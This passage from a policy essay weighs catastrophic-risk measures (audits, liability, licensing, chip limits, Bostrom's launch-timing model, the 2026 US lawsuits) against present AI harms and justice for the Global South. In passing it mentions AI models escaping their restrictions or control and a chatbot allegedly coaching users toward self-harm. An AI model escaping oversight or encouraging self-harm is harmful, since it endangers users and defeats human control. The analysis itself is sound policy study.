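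The administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025. A year later, The National (2026) reported that a related group of outside experts no longer had "safety" in its name either and would now focus on innovation and adoption. Both fields lost to a government that wanted faster growth and disliked anything it considered ideological. If they had simply been competing for the government's attention, one should have gained what the other lost.

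In Britain, alarm about catastrophe probably still affected which risks stayed in the remit. Kyle's letter cited a warning from Bengio's 2025 safety report that AI models might become dangerous without any malicious person directing them. The government justified the new remit as a focus on the "most serious" risks, and years of warnings about engineered diseases and runaway AI had made it easy to say which those were. A minister who wanted to stop talking about discrimination for other reasons could say the decision was based on severity.

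According to Rachovitsa, the institute removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" from its public materials and replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience". Under the old wording, its staff might have asked which people AI was hurting and whether a catastrophe would hit the same people hardest.

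## Do measures against catastrophe help or hurt the people harmed now?

A government can consider both the risk of catastrophe and the harm AI does now, and still choose a policy that reduces one by making the other worse. Experiments and funding figures on distraction therefore can't settle whether the two concerns compete. That also depends on what particular measures against catastrophe would do for people AI already harms, and on who would pay for them.

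### Droughts and rising seas

Bengio's 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* responded to the charge that emphasizing existential risk takes attention from present harms and from marginalized people. He called this a very important point, but asked whether anyone should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that regulation, audits, tests and oversight would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. He also thought that alarm about catastrophe was speeding up political discussion of AI, and so doing more about present harms than any earlier effort had.

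The comparison works for measures that deal with a shared cause. Greenhouse gases contribute to both droughts and rising seas, so cutting emissions helps with both. But a sea wall does nothing for a farmer whose well has dried up, and paying for the wall leaves the government less money for irrigation. AI policies differ in the same way. Mandatory testing before release could catch both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps people make weapons, whereas research on controlling superintelligence may do nothing for a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

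Bengio cited statements by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak as political evidence, but that evidence has weakened since 2023 because their successors have retreated from work on bias.

Some AI ethicists have tried to reconcile concern about catastrophe with concern about present harms through ordinary risk management. A chemical company may have to prevent spills this year while also preparing for the decline of a business that depends on fossil fuels. Its managers estimate how likely and severe each danger is, respond in proportion, and check that the responses are compatible. They can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. People who fear extinction and people who study bias could use the same method, and could support the same law even if they disagreed about the probabilities.

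However, a company's managers are protecting their own company, while the people who decide how to respond to AI's risks are often not the people who would suffer from them. "Transferring" a risk can then mean leaving it to someone with less power. Critics who think that talk of existential risk hides a harmful ideology are also unlikely to fill in a chart of probabilities with its supporters. The method is still useful for checking whether a response to one danger makes another worse.

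### Audits and liability

The table compares four measures that governments could use against catastrophe.

| Measure | Against catastrophe | For people harmed now | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can find dangerous abilities before release | Can find biased or faulty decisions, if auditors look for them | Developers and their customers, with small companies paying the largest share of their income |
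| Liability | Gives companies a reason to be careful, up to the amount they can pay | Compensates victims who can get to court | Companies that cause harm, their insurers and their customers |
| Licensing of the largest models | Lets a government stop a dangerous system early | Does little about small systems that cause harm | Developers, new competitors and people who wait for useful products |
| Limits on chips or model access | Leaves fewer people able to build or misuse dangerous systems | May reduce fraud and other misuse, but leaves powerful institutions with access | Countries, companies and researchers without access |

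Audits come closest to what Bengio describes. An auditor looking for bias might check whether a system wrongly flags immigrants for fraud more often than citizens, while one looking for catastrophic risks might spend weeks trying to make a model help with a weapon or escape its restrictions. These jobs require different skills, and a system that passes one test could fail the other. But both auditors need a legal right to examine the system, independence from its developer, and permission to publish what they find. A law that guaranteed these conditions for one kind of audit would be fairly easy to extend to the other.

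Regulators also have to use their powers. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The researcher Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted an audit. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether it applies to them.

Audits also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $200,000 audit would cost a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue 0.002% of that revenue, but it would cost a Nairobi start-up with $1 million a fifth. Governments could reduce this burden by subsidizing audits for small companies, or by requiring audits only where a failure could do serious damage.

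Liability can more directly help people who are being harmed now, because a court can order a company to compensate them. But it works poorly for people who can't afford a lawyer or whose courts have no power over the company. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenyan courts, but winning and collecting damages from a foreign company can still take years.

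Liability for a catastrophe is limited by how much a company can pay, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion (0.001 × $10 trillion), but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million (0.001 × $500 billion). If it considered only that loss, it would have a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

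The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. People who sued over harms they had already suffered could then also make a catastrophe less likely. This would work only where the two dangers had the same cause, since a company that lost a case over biased hiring software, for example, would learn nothing about how to control a superintelligence.

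### Licences and limits on access

A government can refuse to license an AI system that has not yet hurt anyone. Bengio includes licensing among the general policies that governments can adopt without knowing exactly what form a dangerous technology will take.

How much licensing helps people harmed now depends on which systems need a licence. A requirement for only the largest models, like other rules based on computing power, would miss smaller systems that do harm. A requirement based on use would cover those systems, but it might miss a dangerous general-purpose model that nobody had yet put to a particular use. The European Union's AI Act has rules of both kinds, although it doesn't require a licence for the largest models.

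Licensing could also protect established companies from competition, which is part of Gebru's worry about regulatory capture. Bengio shares the concern about power. He wants a broad and representative group to govern superhuman AI and everyone to share the profits, but a licensing law alone would achieve neither.

For systems that developers can't show to be safe, Bengio also favours strict limits on access. His reasoning is partly arithmetical. Suppose a million people can use a dangerous system, and each has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

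1 − (1 − 0.0000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

With only a thousand users, the probability falls to about 0.01%. Cutting access to a thousandth therefore reduces the risk by nearly as much.

That calculation assumes that the thousand users who keep access are no more dangerous than the people who lose it. They could be more dangerous if they work for armies or for companies racing to build the most powerful system. The institutions that keep access may also be the ones causing harm now. A rule that stopped a fraudster from using a model but let an army choose targets with it would do little for people living in a war zone.

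Limits on access can also deprive poorer people of useful tools. A researcher in Lagos who can download a model can adapt it to a local language and look for bias that its developers missed. If only approved organizations had access, she would need their permission. Bengio also proposes that people register in person for internet accounts that let them act online, partly to protect democracy from fake identities. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, so a strict version of that rule could exclude some of the world's poorest people.

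Governments have started to restrict particular models. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) that the US government had suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 by mid-June 2026.

### The American chip rule of January 2025

Limits on chips could hurt poorer countries most. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule limiting who could buy advanced AI chips. Officials wanted to stop China from getting the chips through other countries, and to keep the most powerful AI systems in places they considered secure.

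The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, which put Haiti, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo in the same group as China and Russia. More than 100 other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, faced a basic limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each from 2025 to 2027. They could buy more through special authorizations, and small orders did not count towards the limit.

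Few of the poorest countries would have reached that limit soon. In 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies announced plans for about 12,000 Nvidia chips across five countries, less than a quarter of one country's basic allowance. The limit would have mattered sooner to countries such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, which were planning very large data centres.

The rule could have done more lasting damage by determining where companies built data centres. To get a general authorization, a large American cloud company would have had to keep at least three-quarters of its advanced computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. None of the 18 was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Businesses and universities there could still have rented computing power from abroad, but they would have depended on foreign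 companies and laws.

In return, people harmed by AI would have gained little. The limits did not address biased decisions or exploited labour. They might have hindered some governments' surveillance, but a surveillance system needs far fewer chips than the largest AI models.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The country limits therefore never restricted anyone's purchases. Separate controls on sales to China and other embargoed countries continued.

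Access remained unequal after the withdrawal. That November the Commerce Department authorized two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Countries with money to invest and strategic importance can negotiate such deals more easily than Malawi can.

The 2025 rule is an imperfect example of a measure against catastrophe because it was motivated more by rivalry with China than by fear of runaway AI. But anyone who tried to prevent a catastrophe by controlling chips would also have to decide which countries could buy them. If those countries were chosen for their wealth or alliances, poorer countries would again bear the burden of protection that others had designed.

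### The case for launching sooner

Slowing AI could also lead to more deaths by delaying medical progress. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people alive today, whereas his earlier work on existential risk focused mainly on future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-controlled superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner than people who are comfortable and healthy, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore tend to favour a shorter delay.

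In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Launching it increases their quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

Here x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, m<sub>0</sub> is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m<sub>1</sub> is the yearly risk after a successful launch. q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. Bostrom sets m<sub>0</sub> at 1/40, which gives an average of 40 more years of life, and m<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400, about the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If quality of life stays the same, launching increases life expectancy as long as x is below about 97%.

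That figure assumes that a successful launch would give people another 1,400 years of life. If it gave them 60 more years instead of the 40 they would have without it, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%. Many people would also refuse to risk the life they have for a chance at a much longer one. Bostrom's more complicated models account for this reluctance and for people caring less about the distant future.

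He also considers how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. If the initial risk is p<sub>0</sub> and falls continuously at rate r, the delay that maximizes life expectancy is

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub> × (m<sub>0</sub> + r) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help.

Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and another year of safety work would reduce that to 18%. The table shows the chance of surviving to benefit under each option for two people with different yearly risks of death.

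| | Person with low mortality | Person with high mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk of death in a year | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance of surviving an immediate launch | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of surviving the year and then the launch | 0.995 × 0.82 = 81.6% | 0.95 × 0.82 = 77.9% |
| Better choice | Wait a year | Launch now |

The break-even point is a yearly risk of death of 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. Above that, a person is more likely to die while waiting than to be saved by the extra safety work. If the risk from AI kept falling by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be about 15.5 years for the first person and zero for the second. The formula keeps a person's ordinary risk of death constant, so it overstates how long an ageing person should wait.

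People with a 5% yearly risk of death are usually old. Americans reach that risk at around 80. Poor countries have younger populations, so a smaller share of their people may die each year than in rich countries. About 1.3% of Japan's population dies each year, more than twice the share in Uganda.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, despite being younger, but this isn't true for every pair of countries. The median person in Japan is about 49 and can expect roughly 36 more years. The median person in Ethiopia is about 19 and can expect around 50, so on life expectancy alone, the Ethiopian has more reason to wait.

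The argument is stronger when it compares people of the same age. A 60-year-old labourer in a poor country is more likely to die this year than a 60-year-old lawyer in a rich one, so delaying AI's launch is more dangerous for the labourer. But he gains from an earlier launch only if its benefits reach him.

### Would the benefits reach the poor?

Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he leaves the question of who would benefit outside the scope of his paper. The answer could reverse the paper's result for a poor person.

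Suppose a rich person and a poor person each expect to live for another 40 years, and a successful launch would produce a treatment that adds 20. The rich person would certainly get it, but the poor person would have only a 1-in-10 chance. If the launch succeeded, the rich person would expect 60 more years and the poor person 42 (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60).

If an immediate launch carried a 20% risk of extinction, both people would face the same chance of being killed, but the rich person would get most of the benefit. The rich person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 48 (0.8 × 60), while the poor person's would fall from 40 to 33.6 (0.8 × 42). The highest risk worth taking would be 33% for the rich person but less than 5% for the poor one.

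This objection is weaker if the treatment is as powerful as Bostrom imagines. With a 1-in-10 chance of living another 1,400 years, the poor person's life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% would be worth taking by this measure. So whether the poor should want a faster launch depends on both how large the benefits are and who gets them.

The history of HIV treatment gives some support to both sides. Effective drug combinations became available in rich countries in 1996 and often cost more than $10,000 a year. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were receiving it. Cheap generic drugs, campaigning and foreign aid eventually brought treatment to more than 20 million people in the region, but millions had died before it reached them.

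Many deaths in poor countries are also preventable without superintelligence. If better health care and clean water cut a person's yearly risk of death from 5% to 0.5%, the better choice in the example would change from launching now to waiting. In Bostrom's models too, lower ordinary mortality makes a longer delay worthwhile.

Other critics object to how people might use the argument. One commenter in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, expected people to cite the calculation in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away most moral and practical problems. In reply, another commenter defended the calculation as one part of a more complete moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

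Bostrom suggests moving quickly until people know how to build superintelligence, then being ready to pause briefly before fully releasing it. He also warns that a poorly designed pause could backfire. For example, a national security exemption might shift AI development from civilian companies to the military, which would be a bad result for people who already object to AI's use in war.

### Lawsuits and a bill in 2026

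In 2026 several American lawsuits combined complaints about present harms with demands to restrict future AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and addicted children, and it blamed these harms on OpenAI's drive to win the AI race. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

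Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers. The states allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

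These lawsuits address both kinds of harm, but they often seek a different remedy for each. Penalties for endangering teenagers could make OpenAI fix its current chatbot, while a ban on self-improving models would not. Florida's demand for outside oversight is closer to the shared approach Bengio proposed, because inspectors could test new models for both dangers to children and loss of control.

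On 12 November Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks. A year earlier, Public Citizen was campaigning against bias in the chatbot Grok and tracking laws on the use of AI in health coverage decisions. Its part in the suit is evidence that people who work on present harms can also take catastrophe seriously.

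The suit is mostly about catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful: self-improving AI, the development of AGI or superintelligence, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. Hacking is already happening, but none of the five concerns biased decisions, surveillance or exploited labour. An order against new models might slow job losses or data centre construction, but it wouldn't fix the systems already in use.

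The plaintiffs also quote AI executives' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. They can use these warnings to demand a court order without trusting the executives. Gebru, by contrast, argues that such warnings help companies avoid regulation. In a separate statement, Public Citizen accused the companies of fighting regulation and then asking for help with the dangers they had created.

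The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advanced AI (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026), which appears to support the distraction hypothesis. But they also had a legal reason to say so. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting resources to fight an unfair practice. The claim is therefore some evidence of a trade-off, but it doesn't show how much work on present harms the groups gave up.

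Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit with the opposite complaint, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Sanders had already campaigned on present and near-term harms to workers. In October 2025 he released a Senate staff report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

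A pause might address both of Sanders's concerns by slowing job losses and the development of dangerous systems. Someone wrongly refused a job or a benefit by existing software would gain only if the new department had the power and the will to help. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban alone would address one route to catastrophe but few present harms.

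The state lawsuits do the most to address both present harms and catastrophe, while the non-profits' suit relies mainly on the case for preventing catastrophe. All of these efforts are American, and none would pay for the clinics or reliable power supplies that could help poorer countries survive a disaster. A successful freeze would still affect people in those countries by protecting them from new dangers and delaying any benefits.

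## Who imposes the risk, and who speaks for those who would bear it?

American judges and legislators will decide the outcome of the lawsuits and bills of 2026, and most of the companies involved are American. But a catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no part in building AI or deciding how to restrain it. Abungu and colleagues object to this when they call mass death in the Global South "particularly unjust", and their objection doesn't depend on who would suffer most.

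### Risk without consent

Abungu and colleagues make the point in one sentence without developing it, but philosophers who study risk have worked out what such a complaint requires. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others. Others may override that right if the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most people endangered by cars also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and can vote on speed limits.

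Hansson needs the exception because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. If everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive a car or light a stove. In 1974, Robert Nozick considered addressing this problem by allowing people to impose some risks if they compensated those they endangered.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies that build highly capable AI expose people in the Global South to a chance of death.
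2. Those people have not agreed to this, either directly or through governments with a say in the decision.
3. They get neither compensation nor a fair share of the benefits.
4. Exposing people to a serious risk on these terms is unjust.
5. Therefore, the companies are treating people in the Global South unjustly.

Critics who think an AI takeover is impossible can still accept the first premise, since engineered diseases or worse wars would be enough to make it true. The second premise is true of nearly everyone. A nurse in Ohio hasn't agreed to the risk either, but she can vote for legislators who have power over the companies, and her state can sue them.

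The third premise is the least certain. If AI produced cheap treatments for malaria and tuberculosis, people in poor countries might gain more from it than anyone else, and the risk would come closer to being part of Hansson's fair system. Nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk, though some might, given how much people in countries such as Brazil and India trust AI.

The argument doesn't assume that the poor would be hit hardest. Suppose an engineer in California and a farmer in Malawi each have a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The engineer earns a large salary from building the system and could resign, while the farmer earns nothing from it and has no influence over it, so the farmer has a complaint that the engineer lacks. The argument therefore applies even to extinction, which the unequal-impact reply can't easily cover. The engineer's own danger doesn't excuse her,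 just as a drunk driver who risks his own life still wrongs the pedestrians he endangers.

Compensation alone would be a poor standard of fairness. Suppose the engineer would accept $1,000 to bear an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, while the farmer would accept $20 because he is poor and needs money more urgently. If paying people enough to get their agreement made the risk fair, a company could fairly save money by endangering farmers instead of engineers, even though the farmer's life is worth no less than the engineer's.

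Philosophers also disagree about whether a risk wrongs anybody if the disaster never happens. Stephen Perry has argued that being at risk is not in itself a harm. John Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk can still wrong people, because it takes away safe options. On Oberdiek's view, the farmer could have a complaint today, because he can't choose to live in a world without dangerous AI. Abungu and colleagues claim less, calling the deaths unjust but not the risk itself.

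### The comparison with climate change

Poor countries already make a similar complaint about climate change. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but has produced only about 3% of the carbon dioxide released so far from fossil fuels. In 1993 the philosopher Henry Shue distinguished the emissions people need to survive from those that come from luxuries, and argued that it would be unfair to make the poor give up necessities so that the rich could keep their luxuries. A similar distinction could separate an AI system that diagnoses tuberculosis from one that a company builds to get ahead of a rival.

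The comparison with climate change is imperfect. Scientists have measured the warming that emissions cause, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is in dispute. But responsibility for a catastrophe would be easier to assign with AI, because only a few companies build the most capable systems, while billions of people produce emissions.

Climate diplomacy also shows how little a widely accepted complaint may achieve. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for countries that climate change has damaged, but by 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion. After a campaign started by law students from Pacific islands, the International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and may owe reparations if they fail, but its opinion is not binding. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the United States has refused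 to give any more money to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries, and has given up its seat on the fund's board.

### Duties to descendants

Abungu and colleagues also argue that extinction would conflict with care for future generations, a value they find in the traditions of many ethnic communities in the Global South. If they are right, concern about extinction has roots outside Western philosophy. But their only support is a footnote citing three pages on southern African communities, published in 1955 by the anthropologist Isaac Schapera. That is very little evidence for a claim about more than 130 countries.

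The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described a traditional African view that land belongs to a whole community, including its ancestors and people not yet born. In this view, the living owe it to their ancestors to leave the land in good condition. Kevin Behrens, a philosopher in South Africa, has found similar ideas in the work of other African thinkers.

The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti took a very different view, claiming in 1969 that traditional African thought had almost no concept of a distant future, partly because the East African languages he studied had no words for one. Kwame Gyekye, another Ghanaian philosopher, replied that Mbiti had generalized from a few languages to a continent, and that Akan, a language of Ghana, has such words. Scholars, including Abungu, still study the question. His work covers traditional African thought on the long-term future, according to *Cecil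 Abungu*, his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

The duty Wiredu describes differs from longtermism. People who hold land in trust need descendants to pass it on to, so extinction would make their duty impossible to fulfil. But they have no duty to create as many descendants as possible, and the 10<sup>16</sup> future people in some longtermist calculations would not make their duty any stronger. They would also fail in it if they let a mining company poison a river to extract metals for computers. The duty therefore supports both Singh and Vale's environmental concerns and the fear of extinction, but doesn't determine which should come first.

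### Making a disaster less deadly

A government in a poor country can do little about how an American company trains its models. In the formula R = H × E × V, it has hardly any control over H, the probability of the hazard. It has more control over exposure (E) and vulnerability (V), because it can build clinics, store grain and help people leave dangerous places.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that existential risk researchers have focused too much on hazards. Civilizations have often collapsed slowly, through weaknesses that made fairly small shocks disastrous. A world that prevented nuclear war and engineered plagues could still succumb decades later to social strife or ecosystem collapse.

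The three researchers sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. The table gives one of their examples of each type, followed by an example that could matter in a poor country during an AI catastrophe.

| Type | Cause | Example from Liu and colleagues | Possible example in a poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human nature or the physical world | People need food, water and air | The same |
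| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | No system to deflect asteroids | A district with no clinic |
| Active | People's own arrangements create a weakness | Dependence on a few staple crops | A city that imports most of its grain through one port |
| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness for a purpose | Spies keep software flaws secret so that they can use them | A government leaves phones insecure so that it can watch dissidents |

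The types call for different remedies. More money can provide a clinic, but it won't make phones secure if the government wants them insecure. Liu and colleagues classify exposure in a similar way and warn that people sometimes choose it. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe, because people had other reasons to live there.

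Liu and colleagues write about the vulnerability of humanity as a whole and mention global inequality only in passing, as something that increases exposure. They also accept that reducing vulnerability may be useless against the most extreme hazards. Their examples are physical disasters that would make this part of space uninhabitable, but a superintelligence determined to kill everyone might be another, since measures such as grain reserves would do little to stop it. Resilience therefore helps mainly in disasters that leave survivors, which are also the disasters to which the unequal-impact reply applies best.

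Resilience helps whatever causes the disaster. Suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 people in a certain country, and each year there is a 1% chance of one that AI helped to cause and a 2% chance of one with other causes. The expected toll is then 3,000 deaths a year. AI safeguards that halved the chance of an AI-related pandemic would save an average of 500 lives a year, while better health care that halved the death rate in any pandemic would save 1,500.

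But the same safeguards would also protect other countries, while each country needs its own clinics. If 100 countries were in the same position, the safeguards would save 50,000 lives a year, while one country's clinics would save 1,500. A donor who wants to protect as many people as possible may therefore have good reason to pay for safeguards first, especially if clinics in 100 countries would cost far more than the safeguards.

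Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say it "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning models or restricting access to them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up with the best ones. They instead favour screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and finding the security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do.

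Kapoor and Narayanan, who have the United States in mind, admit that this approach is hard for governments because it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislatures to fund them. It would often be harder in the Global South, where Abungu and colleagues identify weak institutions as one of the main vulnerabilities, so the countries that most need resilience may be the least able to build it without help.

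Abungu and colleagues instead want Global South countries to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, and to form coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. They expect domestic measures to have limited use, since people can get around national blocks on AI software and the data centres that run it may be abroad. They wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. In at least one related case, Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta that July to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, a ban it lifted about two months later.

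Their argument shows that it is hard to keep AI out of a country, but not that clinics and food reserves would fail to save lives once a disaster had begun, so a government could reasonably do both. It also seems unfair for Malawi to pay for the protection if an American company creates the danger.

### How much catastrophe money buys protection for the poor?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving, recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of this went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, while all other global catastrophic risks received about $161,000. Its author has the impression that general resilience received a larger share in earlier years.

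None of the organizations on the fund's list seems to run a health system, food reserve or safety net in a poor country. The closest is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people if harvests fail around the world. The panels recommended $30,000 for it, less than a thousandth of the total. The biosecurity grants include $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could protect people everywhere by making an engineered pandemic less likely, but it wouldn't help a hospital cope with one.

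This was only one donor's giving in one year, and other donors classify their grants differently. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell-recommended programmes comes from its global health budget, but a child who has been vaccinated and treated for malaria may also be better able to survive a new disease. Governments do pay directly for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which they set up at the World Bank in 2022, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds to help 75 countries detect and respond to outbreaks. But the World Bank and WHO had estimated that developing countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad.

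Philanthropists concerned about AI could not make up for recent cuts in government aid. Common Dreams cites an OECD figure that development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the steepest annual drop on record. A drop of that size from the 2024 total of about $212 billion is roughly $49 billion, more than 1,400 times the total funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended.

AI companies may eventually provide larger sums. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". In October 2025, the foundation announced a commitment of that size, divided between health research and technical work on resilience. Either could help poor countries, but new drugs won't help people in districts that have no clinic to prescribe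 them.

### Who chose the priority?

Critics who share Singh and Vale's suspicion of a Northern agenda may also suspect that defenders use the poor to justify priorities the poor did not set. Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who introduced a webinar on the subject for the American think tank Brookings (2025), said that accounts of AI safety often put Western perspectives and technical risks first and neglect wider social harms.

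Kenya's ILINA Program, which Abungu coordinates, is the best-known counterexample, though critics could find support for their suspicion in its documents. A call for applications from the ILINA Program (2024) invited young Africans to work on animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and biology. These are familiar priorities of effective altruism, and the call did not list poverty. The topics in the ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* include how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risks from highly capable AI, which assumes that they should be.

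Money from rich countries also supports the work. The ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asked donors to fund $12,000 stipends for fellows, in line with what other fellowships on existential risk from AI pay. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for ILINA, a little over 1% of that funding round, to go through a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

But African organizations with other priorities depend on outside money too. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African group that works on responsible AI, lists Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation among those it has worked with. If foreign support discredited ILINA's agenda, it would discredit much of the work on other priorities too. It would also be condescending to assume that Kenyan lawyers who worry about extinction must have adopted that concern from their donors.

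ILINA's agenda has also become more distinctive. A later list of its topics, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, includes collecting evidence on AI's effects in African countries, testing whether people can misuse AI for surveillance and censorship, and studying how European AI law will affect the Global South. Another topic is "threat modelling" for the Global South, which means tracing, step by step, how AI could cause harm there. Researchers who do this could find that the greatest danger differs from the one their funders had in mind.

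AI safety is still a small research field in Africa, and it often depends on foreign expertise. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme in Cape Town for ten researchers. A South African organization ran it, but the mentors included researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto.

Other African groups begin by consulting locally. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* draws on discussions with experts and institutions on the continent, and says that AI brings Africans different opportunities and challenges from those elsewhere. The dialogue is open to every UN member state, which makes it more representative than the early AI summits, but it can't compel companies to act.

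### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Eight of the countries were in the Global South, as the term is usually used in this argument: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Only three of Africa's 54 states signed, and Rwanda was the only signatory that the World Bank classed as low-income.

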